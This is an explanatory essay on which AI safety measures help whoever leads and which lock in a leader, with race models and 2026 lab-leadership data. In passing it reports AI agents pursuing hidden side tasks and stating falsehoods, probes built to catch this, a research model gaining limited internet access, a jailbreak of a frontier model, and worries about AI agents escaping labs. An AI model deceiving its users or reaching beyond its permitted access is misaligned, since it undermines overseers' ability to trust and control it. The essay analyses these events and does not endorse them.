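# AI safety measures that help whoever leads and measures that lock in the leader

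## What does it mean for a safety measure to favour whoever is ahead?

AI safety measures are technical methods, company practices and government rules for making serious harm from artificial intelligence less likely. Examples include research on training a model to do what its developer wants, locks on a company's servers, and limits on who may buy advanced chips. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable systems, and safety measures affect that competition to very different degrees. Some reduce the risk no matter who leads, while others work at least partly by keeping someone in the lead.

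A method for catching a model in a lie is a good example of a measure that helps whoever is ahead. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works, to spot when the model states something it has reason to believe is false. They built a dataset of 163,016 example transcripts for this, then tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary job and, in some runs, a hidden second job that the user had not asked for. On one set of these scenarios, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% (guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%), against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions. The researchers, most of them at FAR.AI, trained probes on both Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3.5) and American ones (Nvidia's Nemotron 3). They released the dataset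 and code publicly, so developers in both countries can start using the method at the same time.

(The probes are not a finished lie detector. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, includes a trial of simpler probes on another model. Their AUROC for outright falsification was 97.9%, which sounds excellent, but they caught only 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the allowance fell to 1%. Still, a weak method of this kind is equally weak for every developer.)

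A company might store the file containing its best model on isolated, encrypted servers, give only a few employees access, and monitor for copying. Nobody else gets any direct use out of these protections. If the company is ahead, they stop its rivals from catching up by theft.

### The terms

The *leader* is the company or state with the most capable AI systems at a given time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of firms that can race or pause, uses the term in the same way, calling the firm ahead the leader and any firm strictly behind a follower. Companies and states need separate treatment. For example, an American embargo on chip sales to China can affect which state leads but does little to determine which American company does.

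The *lead* is the gap between the leader and the next actor, measured in months of progress. It matters because the leader could spend that time being careful. In the pacing strategy of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety work can support, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. A single figure for the lead can be misleading, because an actor could be further ahead at some tasks than at others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

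*Model weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight release, describes them as capturing what the model has learned, so others who have them can reuse and modify the model. Whoever copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. *Compute* means the chips and chip time that developers need to train and run models.

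*Alignment* here means making an AI system act as its developer intends. Many writers define it more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it by human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates the question of whether a system obeys from the question of whether its *principal*, the person or body whose instructions it serves, has good aims.

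A *unipolar* world has one dominant AI actor, and a *multipolar* world has several of comparable strength. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers one version of this choice, whether the West should merge its work on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) into one project. The paper finds it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad. Its tentative guess is that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power, and it prefers supporting work that is "robustly good" with one project or with several.

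### Two tests

Suppose that several actors might end up in the lead, and number them *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The *outcome test* compares how things would go with and without the measure under each possible leader *i*. The difference is $D_i$, which is positive if the measure makes the outcome better. A measure passes if $D_i$ is zero or positive for every plausible leader. A large benefit under one leader does not make up for harm under another, since nobody knows which of them will lead.

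A measure passes the *lead test* if the gap, $G$, ends up about where it would have been without the measure. This comparison matters for vaults. If the leader is six months ahead and a theft would cut that to one month, a vault that stops the theft keeps $G$ at six months, which is five months more than it would have been without the vault.

Both tests come out of one piece of arithmetic. Let $p_i$ be the chance that actor *i* leads and $V_i$ the value of the outcome if it does, and let a prime mark the same quantities with the measure in place, so that $D_i = V_i' - V_i$. The expected gain from the measure is then

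$$\sum_i p_i' V_i' - \sum_i p_i V_i \;=\; \sum_i p_i D_i \;+\; \sum_i (p_i' - p_i)\,V_i'$$

The first sum on the right is what the measure does under each leader. If no $D_i$ is negative, this sum cannot be negative either, whatever the chances are. The second sum is what the measure does by changing who leads, and its sign depends on whom one trusts: shifting probability from one actor to another is a gain only if the outcome under the second is better. $G$ serves as a rough stand-in for this second sum, because a longer gap today makes it likelier that today's leader is still in front later. It is an imperfect one. (A longer lead can also change the $D_i$ themselves, by giving the leader time to be careful, or the freedom not to bother.)

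A measure can pass either test and fail the other. A vault may pass on outcomes and fail on the lead, because theft puts a dangerous model into more hands whoever built it. Preventing theft could well make $D_i$ positive for every *i* while also making $G$ longer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, could do the opposite. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. If every developer adopts such a technique at once, $G$ hardly changes, but they all reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If the gain in safety is too small to make up for that, $D_i$ is negative for every *i*.

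In a worse case, a method makes models obey their developers more reliably, and the leading company's chief executive intends to use an obedient model to seize power. The method then makes things worse under that leader, even if $G$ does not change.

Bucknall and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction when they list the dangers of working on safety with a rival. Joint research may advance the global frontier of capabilities, which can turn a $D_i$ negative, and it may help the rival gain on the leader, which shortens $G$. Their other two dangers, the leaking of sensitive information and the chance for a partner to plant something harmful, come more from cooperating than from the measure itself.

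### Neutral, entrenching, specific

A measure is *leader-neutral* if it lowers risk, or at least does not raise it, under every plausible leader and leaves the lead about the same. It is *leader-entrenching* if it lengthens or protects the lead of whoever is ahead when it is applied. It is *leader-specific* if it raises the chance that one named company or state leads, whether or not that actor is ahead now. These labels are descriptive, not established terms in the literature.

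The nearest established idea to "leader-neutral" is probably what Casper and colleagues call an "area of mutual interest", meaning safety work that benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. An even closer example is older. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and fewer accidental explosions would benefit both sides, whichever had the better arsenal.

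People often confuse entrenching measures with specific ones, because the two have the same effect as long as the favoured actor is in front. Their effects differ once that actor falls behind. Suppose country A bans the sale of advanced chips to country B.

| Measure | Lead while A is ahead | Lead while B is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A published method for detecting lies | about the same | about the same |
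| Strong vaults in both countries | longer | longer |
| A's chip embargo on B | longer | shorter |

If B pulls ahead despite the embargo, the embargo still favours A and now slows the leader. The vaults would protect B's lead just as they protected A's.

A measure's design may differ from the purpose people have for it. American chip controls are leader-specific in both design and purpose; Bucknall and colleagues describe them as "explicitly designed to safeguard an American advantage". Information security is less clear. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists strong information security, to prevent the theft of models, alongside targeted export controls as ways to slow down autocracies. Security measures don't inherently favour democracies, but a programme is leader-specific if a government pays for them at its own companies and nobody else has them.

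### The usual sort

Six measures come up again and again in arguments about AI policy, and the usual sort puts three on each side.

Alignment research, verification and incident reporting count as neutral. Verification here means ways for one company or state to check that another is keeping a promise, such as a cap on the size of training runs. (Engineers, including Casper and colleagues, also use the word for checking that a system meets its specification.) Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or was misused in a way that could do harm. The case for counting these as neutral is that a rival that learns how a system failed can avoid the same failure, and a check on promises is useful only if it works on everybody. Bucknall and colleagues find that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be especially well suited to cooperation between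 rival states, and Casper and colleagues count shared incident reporting among the few research directions that span every area of policy they cover.

Weight security, chip export controls and licensing favour whoever is ahead. Weight security protects a model's files from theft, and licensing requires a company to get a government permit before it trains or releases a sufficiently powerful model. All three measures restrict access to something, whether model weights, chips or permits, that the actors already ahead are the most likely to have.

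This hypothesis is not very secure. It classifies measures mostly by their purpose, but human feedback training has already shown that a safety technique can also serve a purpose other than safety. It also puts each measure in a single category, although the chip embargo would fall into opposite categories depending on who is ahead.

### A list that cuts across the sort

Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), goes about the choice differently. Todd wants plans that do not rest on contested positions or "involve taking one side of a zero-sum competition", and so looks for measures that help, or are at least roughly neutral, from many points of view. Among those, Todd then favours the ones that people neglect most relative to their upside. Eleven priorities come out of this:

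1. Speed up research on alignment, and on control (noticing and stopping a system that misbehaves), before AI progress itself speeds up.
2. Establish what AI can already do, with third-party tests and the tracking of compute.
3. Draw red lines and plan for emergencies, with an off-switch among the plans.
4. Work out how an international slowdown would run, so that it is ready if politicians come to want one.
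5. Maintain a balance of power, and work towards a treaty that shares the benefits of AI.
6. Secure the labs, so that thieves cannot easily take frontier models.
7. Prevent the worst engineered pandemics, for example by monitoring wastewater and stockpiling protective equipment.
8. Prepare for what comes after human-level AI, such as the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of the above.
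10. Alert the public, and train more people to do this work.
11. Improve the list.

Alignment research is first on Todd's list, as the usual sort would suggest. Verification appears under the fourth item, because Todd thinks a pause is impractical unless each party can check that the others are observing it. Neither export controls nor licensing is on the list, although the second item allows for rules that would make companies report some dangerous capabilities. The list and the sort agree fairly well until the sixth item, the vault.

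Todd's case for better security rests entirely on the outcome test. If bad actors can steal a frontier model quickly, nobody has time to put safety measures to work, and dangerous capabilities spread before society can adapt. Poor security also makes it easier for AI agents to escape or to break into other AI companies. Todd doubts that a lab can currently keep out a determined state, but thinks better security would still reduce the number of actors who could get in and lengthen the time they would need. All of these reasons hold whichever company owns the model. The usual sort counts security as entrenching because of its effect on $G$, whereas Todd's reasons concern the $D_i$, so the two classifications can be opposite even if both rest on correct facts.

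Todd's criterion also differs slightly from the outcome test. It requires agreement among the people Todd most respects in the field, whereas the outcome test requires a benefit under each possible leader. For example, most people who worry about AI risk in San Francisco or London might welcome stronger security at American labs, but their agreement would be little evidence of how things would go if a Chinese company led.

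Two items on the list are in tension. Under the fifth, Todd warns that feedback loops let the projects furthest ahead extend their lead, that unchecked control by one company or government could be extremely bad "even if alignment is solved", and that a single leading project would leave the world without a back-up if it went wrong. Yet good security at the leading project removes one way others might have caught up. Todd recommends both items without weighing one against the other.

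## How uncertain is it who will lead, and how the leader will behave?

The expected gain from a safety measure depends on $p_i$, the chance that actor *i* leads, and on $V_i$, how well things go if it does. Arguments about who will win the AI race often fail to separate which company will lead, which country will lead, and how the leader will behave once ahead. The first two concern $p_i$, and the third is part of $V_i$. There is good evidence on which companies have led, less reliable evidence on which countries have, and hardly any on how leaders behave once ahead.

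### Companies

The most useful record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. The scale is arbitrary (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between scores are meaningful. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, one point is a little under a month of progress.

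OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top spot for 352 days from March 2023. No model since has held it for 100 days, and the median is about seven weeks. But the new top model often came from the same company as the last one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the top spot passed from one company to another only nine times between March 2023 and June 2026.

| From | Company on top | Days |
|---|---|---|
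| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | |

OpenAI led for 1,020 of the first 1,183 days, or 86% of the time. Rivals overtook it five times, and it regained the lead within three months after each of the first four.

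Some of these changes in the lead are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. The June 2026 change depends on the version of the index. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro 162.5 to 161.7 in the September data, but an earlier fit had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead 161.3 to 161.0. A later count by Globaia, which runs up to a top score of 174, finds 12 changes between labs. Either way, the top spot has passed to a different company about every four months.

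The current standings are close at the top:

- **Anthropic** set the record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November.
- **OpenAI** shared the top spot with Anthropic in October, when GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Opus 5.5. Its newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's November study *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
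- **Google** reached 166 with Gemini 4 Argon, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described on 23 October as its closest approach to the frontier since February.
- **xAI** scored 156 with Grok 4.6 in August, a level that OpenAI had reached in February.

Informed people can disagree with Epoch AI's index about who is ahead. OpenAI topped that index for all but 23 days between April 2025 and June 2026. But FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, which ranks companies on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research, opens with the question of whether Anthropic and Google will "keep ahead of OpenAI".

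### Countries

Every company in the table is American, counting Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Alphabet. No Chinese model has held the record. The United States has therefore led much more steadily than any one company, and the disagreement is mostly about how far behind China is.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so people often use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for China's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag of an open-weight model doesn't always reflect China's.

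Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months and attributes the lead to the country having around ten times as much compute.

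Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew daily until it reached 93. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and counting from that date gives a lag of 52 days. At the time, the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New American releases probably explain much of the wider gap, though Artificial Analysis also changes the tests between versions of the index.

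The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured in time or in points. Epoch AI's estimates put open models an average of four months behind closed ones, but also an average of 8 points behind, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The two measures probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A single closed release can score far above the best open model, which makes the gap in points large while the lag in months is still short.

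The choice of tests probably matters most. Epoch AI's cyber index uses many benchmarks that its general index leaves out. As Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so some of the cyber gap may be intentional. A model that is behind can still be dangerous, since Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, the open-weight leader on the cyber index, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. On general ability, *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case its figures understate the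 gap. Raschka adds that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models. These corrections mostly point towards a longer gap, so five to eight months seems a better guess for general ability than three.

The American lead over China is the lead of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the index data from September, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 157.3, slightly above the best models from Google (157.1) and xAI (156.2).

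### What could end the turnover

Past changes in who leads are a poor guide to future ones if the leader's advantage starts to compound. The usual worry is that a company with better AI will use it to speed up its AI research, which will make its AI better still.

AI that speeds up research could widen a lead in two ways. Suppose a follower retraces the leader's path $\tau$ months later. If AI makes research run $s$ times faster for both, the follower is still $\tau$ months behind on the calendar, but the gap now covers $s\tau$ months of progress at the old pace. A three-month gap at triple speed would cover nine months of progress at today's pace. The lead would also grow on the calendar if the follower could not get the same speed-up, for example because the leader kept its best models to itself.

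Anthropic briefly planned to give Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a safeguard that would degrade the model's performance for people using it to develop competing AI, without telling them. It dropped the plan after criticism, as the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported.

The evidence on whether research is already accelerating is mixed. The evaluator METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen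 about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's own account, reports more uneven results. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

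Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, in an interview covered by The News International, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile completely.

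DeepMind's report is a useful warning against inferring too much from how much code AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to heeki's summary in *moving faster than policy*, but writing code may not be what limits research. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and concluded that they could "not yet" automate the organisation. The general acceleration in capabilities doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up research, because Epoch AI dates that acceleration to April 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

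If a lead were compounding, the gaps between competitors should also widen, and so far they have not. Google was closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February. The lag of the leading Chinese open-weight models at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best evidence for a compounding lead is Fable 5.2, though it is only one model. Epoch AI's September trend implied a top score of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of trend.

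Compute could also lock the current order in place. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, although smuggled chips make China's share harder to count. This makes a change of leading country less likely, but it is little help in predicting which American company will be ahead. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year, and Google has its own line of chips. Having users may also be an advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull away from open ones by training continuously on user feedback.

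### Conduct

In 2026 a leading company's reputation became a less reliable guide to how it would behave. Anthropic had presented itself as the cautious lab, but in February it dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its rivals also paused. The hidden safeguard in June made some observers more suspicious. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes one comment that Anthropic's people "didn't mean pause AI research, they meant pause your AI research".

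In the same month, the US government intervened over a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would effectively halt new releases. It nevertheless withdrew Fable and its sister model Mythos from all users while it negotiated, which shows that a leading company's conduct depends partly on its government. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* observed that the government and Anthropic had both shown that they could control access to AI, and that businesses and states were now hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off.

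OpenAI moved in the other direction. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests.

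OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions while it was nearly tied with Anthropic, which is evidence of restraint. But the second pause followed an incident and lasted 11 days, which is short even compared with the seven weeks that a typical model leads. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped pause commitments. The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and people who want AI to go faster. It is better evidence of Anthropic's reputation than of what the company would do with a long lead.

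A week later Axios reported that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

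### What a funder could defend

If the lead keeps passing between companies every four months or so, it will change hands about six times in the two years before late 2028, the date assumed to matter here. Knowing who is ahead today would then help very little in predicting who will lead. OpenAI's 86% share of past time in the lead is too high to use as a forecast, because GPT-4's long first year and a few very narrow leads inflate it.

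None of the nine changes in the table went to a Chinese company. If each had an independent chance $q$ of going to one, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-q)^9$, which is below 5% when $q$ is above about 28%. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for something that has never happened in $n$ trials, puts $q$ at $1/(n+2)$, or 9%. The range for $q$ should stay wide, because most of the changes were OpenAI and a rival swapping places and so are not nine independent trials.

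| Company with the most capable AI in late 2028 | Defensible probability |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25–45% |
| OpenAI | 25–45% |
| Google | 10–25% |
| Another American company | 2–10% |
| A Chinese company | 5–25% |

These ranges are judgements, and any numbers within them that add up to 100% seem reasonable. By country, they give the United States 75–95%. A funder who is confident that leads have begun to compound could go above 50% for Anthropic or OpenAI, but would have to explain why the two are still roughly tied.

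How the leader will behave is the most uncertain part of the forecast. If the leading company were six months ahead, the chance that it would spend most of that time on safety could be anywhere from 15% to 60%, since the pauses of 2026 lasted two weeks or less and no company has had to decide whether to give up a six-month lead. The events of 2026 give little reason to use very different numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is even less evidence about how a Chinese company would behave in the lead.

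## Does a longer lead make the race safer, whoever holds it?

A longer lead gives a company more time to be cautious. A company whose nearest rival is a year behind could spend six months testing a new model and still release it first, while one whose rival is two weeks behind would have to give up first place to do the same. This is the best general argument for protecting a lead, and it doesn't depend on who the leader is. If it is right, a leader-entrenching measure could improve the outcome under every plausible leader (a positive $D_i$ for every $i$) because it lengthens $G$.

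The argument that longer leads are safer starts from a common worry that close races are dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if every party cares above all about being first, the world will have less time to work on alignment, and money will move out of safety research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. But the danger of close races doesn't imply that long leads are safe, and formal models of AI races reach different conclusions on whether they are.

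### A model in which a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave the argument its simplest mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of being first. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

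A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth $s - \Delta$ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The follower holds back if

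$$s - \Delta \le s(1 - e), \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or total safety once the lead reaches $e$.

For example, suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.5. Winning would be worth 0.5 to the follower and losing 0.4, so it would choose 0.5.

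| Lead | Disaster risk, enmity 0.5 | Disaster risk, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the formula, a longer lead makes the race safer whichever team has it, but only the gap between the top two teams matters. With Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied, $\Delta$ would be close to zero, and a measure that set the Chinese companies back by another year would not make either American company more careful.

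Enmity also matters as much as the lead, because the formula divides the lead by enmity. If a measure lengthens the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but angers the follower enough to raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity directly, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### How many teams there are, and what they know

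Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$. A large $\mu$ means that skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$, so extra teams crowd the top. If everyone knows everyone's capability and $\mu$ is no larger than $e$, the average risk of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

With $\mu = e = 1$ this is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

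What the teams know about each other changes the risk too, and the direction is surprising. The formulas give these figures for $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$:

| Each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and the strongest of several teams is rarely weak. When every team's capability is public, even a strong leader cuts corners if the next team is close behind. But hiding capabilities from rivals isn't always safer. With two teams and $\mu = e = 0.5$, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know each other's too.

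Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, asked the same question about states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities can both raise and lower risk. In the 2024 journal version, they note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety, and that a state may give up the race if it learns it is far behind, which lowers the risk. A long lead therefore probably does more good if the follower knows about it.

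### The desperate laggard

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the follower never gambles, because the leader always makes sure that gambling isn't quite worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) gives the follower more freedom. In its model, two states race to deploy a technology that could harm both, and each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait, and a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up one level. A version at the limit of what the state understands causes a disaster with probability $\delta_0$. A weaker version, one level below that limit, has a smaller risk $\delta_1$. At level 3, the state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. The payoff is −1 for each state in a disaster, −$e$ for losing (with $e$ less than 1) and 0 for winning.

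Waiting is safe if both states wait. Suppose the two states are tied at level 2. If they both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose $e/2$. Let $w$ be the chance that deploying the weaker version ends the race in that period. Deploying it early saves a state $we/2$ on average but adds a disaster risk of $\delta_1$, so both states wait if $ew \le 2\delta_1$. Stafford and colleagues find no risk at all below this same threshold, whether the states are tied or one is ahead.

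Above that point the answer depends on how hostile the states are and how well the weak version works:

| $e \times w$ | Safer situation | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| up to $2\delta_1$ | no risk in either | waits |
| moderate | one state ahead | waits until it catches up |
| high | a tie | gambles at once |

In the bottom row, the laggard deploys the only version it has, at the limit of its understanding. If it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful but better understood. Stafford and colleagues plot an example with $\delta_0 = 11\%$ and $\delta_1 = 1\%$, so catching up makes each of the laggard's attempts eleven times safer. The leader may also deploy early, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. (They count only the least dangerous equilibrium where there are several, so these are best cases, and the pattern in the table needs some further conditions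 on the risks and the speed of progress.)

A laggard gives up if it is so far behind that even a gamble would almost certainly fail, and the shared risk is then often at its lowest. So when states are very hostile, a very large lead may be safest, a moderate lead most dangerous, and a tie somewhere in between. A measure that lengthened a lead from three months to nine could therefore raise the risk, even if lengthening it to eighteen would have lowered it. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has converted knowledge levels into months.

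China is only months behind, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. Nobody knows how hostile the two governments are to each other, on a scale where 1 means that losing is as bad as a shared catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing the gap. They would rather reduce enmity, because more enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it.

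In a three-state race, one leader and two laggards are the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the weak version works badly. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the weak version works well. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. That arrangement resembles today's race between companies, although the model is about states.

The model also casts some doubt on the benefit of giving a leader more time. If the leader uses that time to make the technology slightly safer, the states may deploy it sooner. This is called risk compensation, where people take more risk because an activity has become safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state uses the riskiest version at any stage below full mastery if its disaster risk is above about 20%. Below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Safety work that cut the risk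 from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Larger safety improvements do eventually reduce the total risk.

A hostile laggard could also attack the leader's projects instead of speeding up its own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation gives both countries the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Allowing for pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. If that is right, a state with a long lead may face sabotage or attack during it.

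### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on laggards. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, each choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2 or 2.4 units against 0.6 or 1 for Safe, depending on the rival's choice. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

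The player who had gone further won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Players with a 90% maximum risk did not choose Unsafe less often than players with a 60% maximum, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

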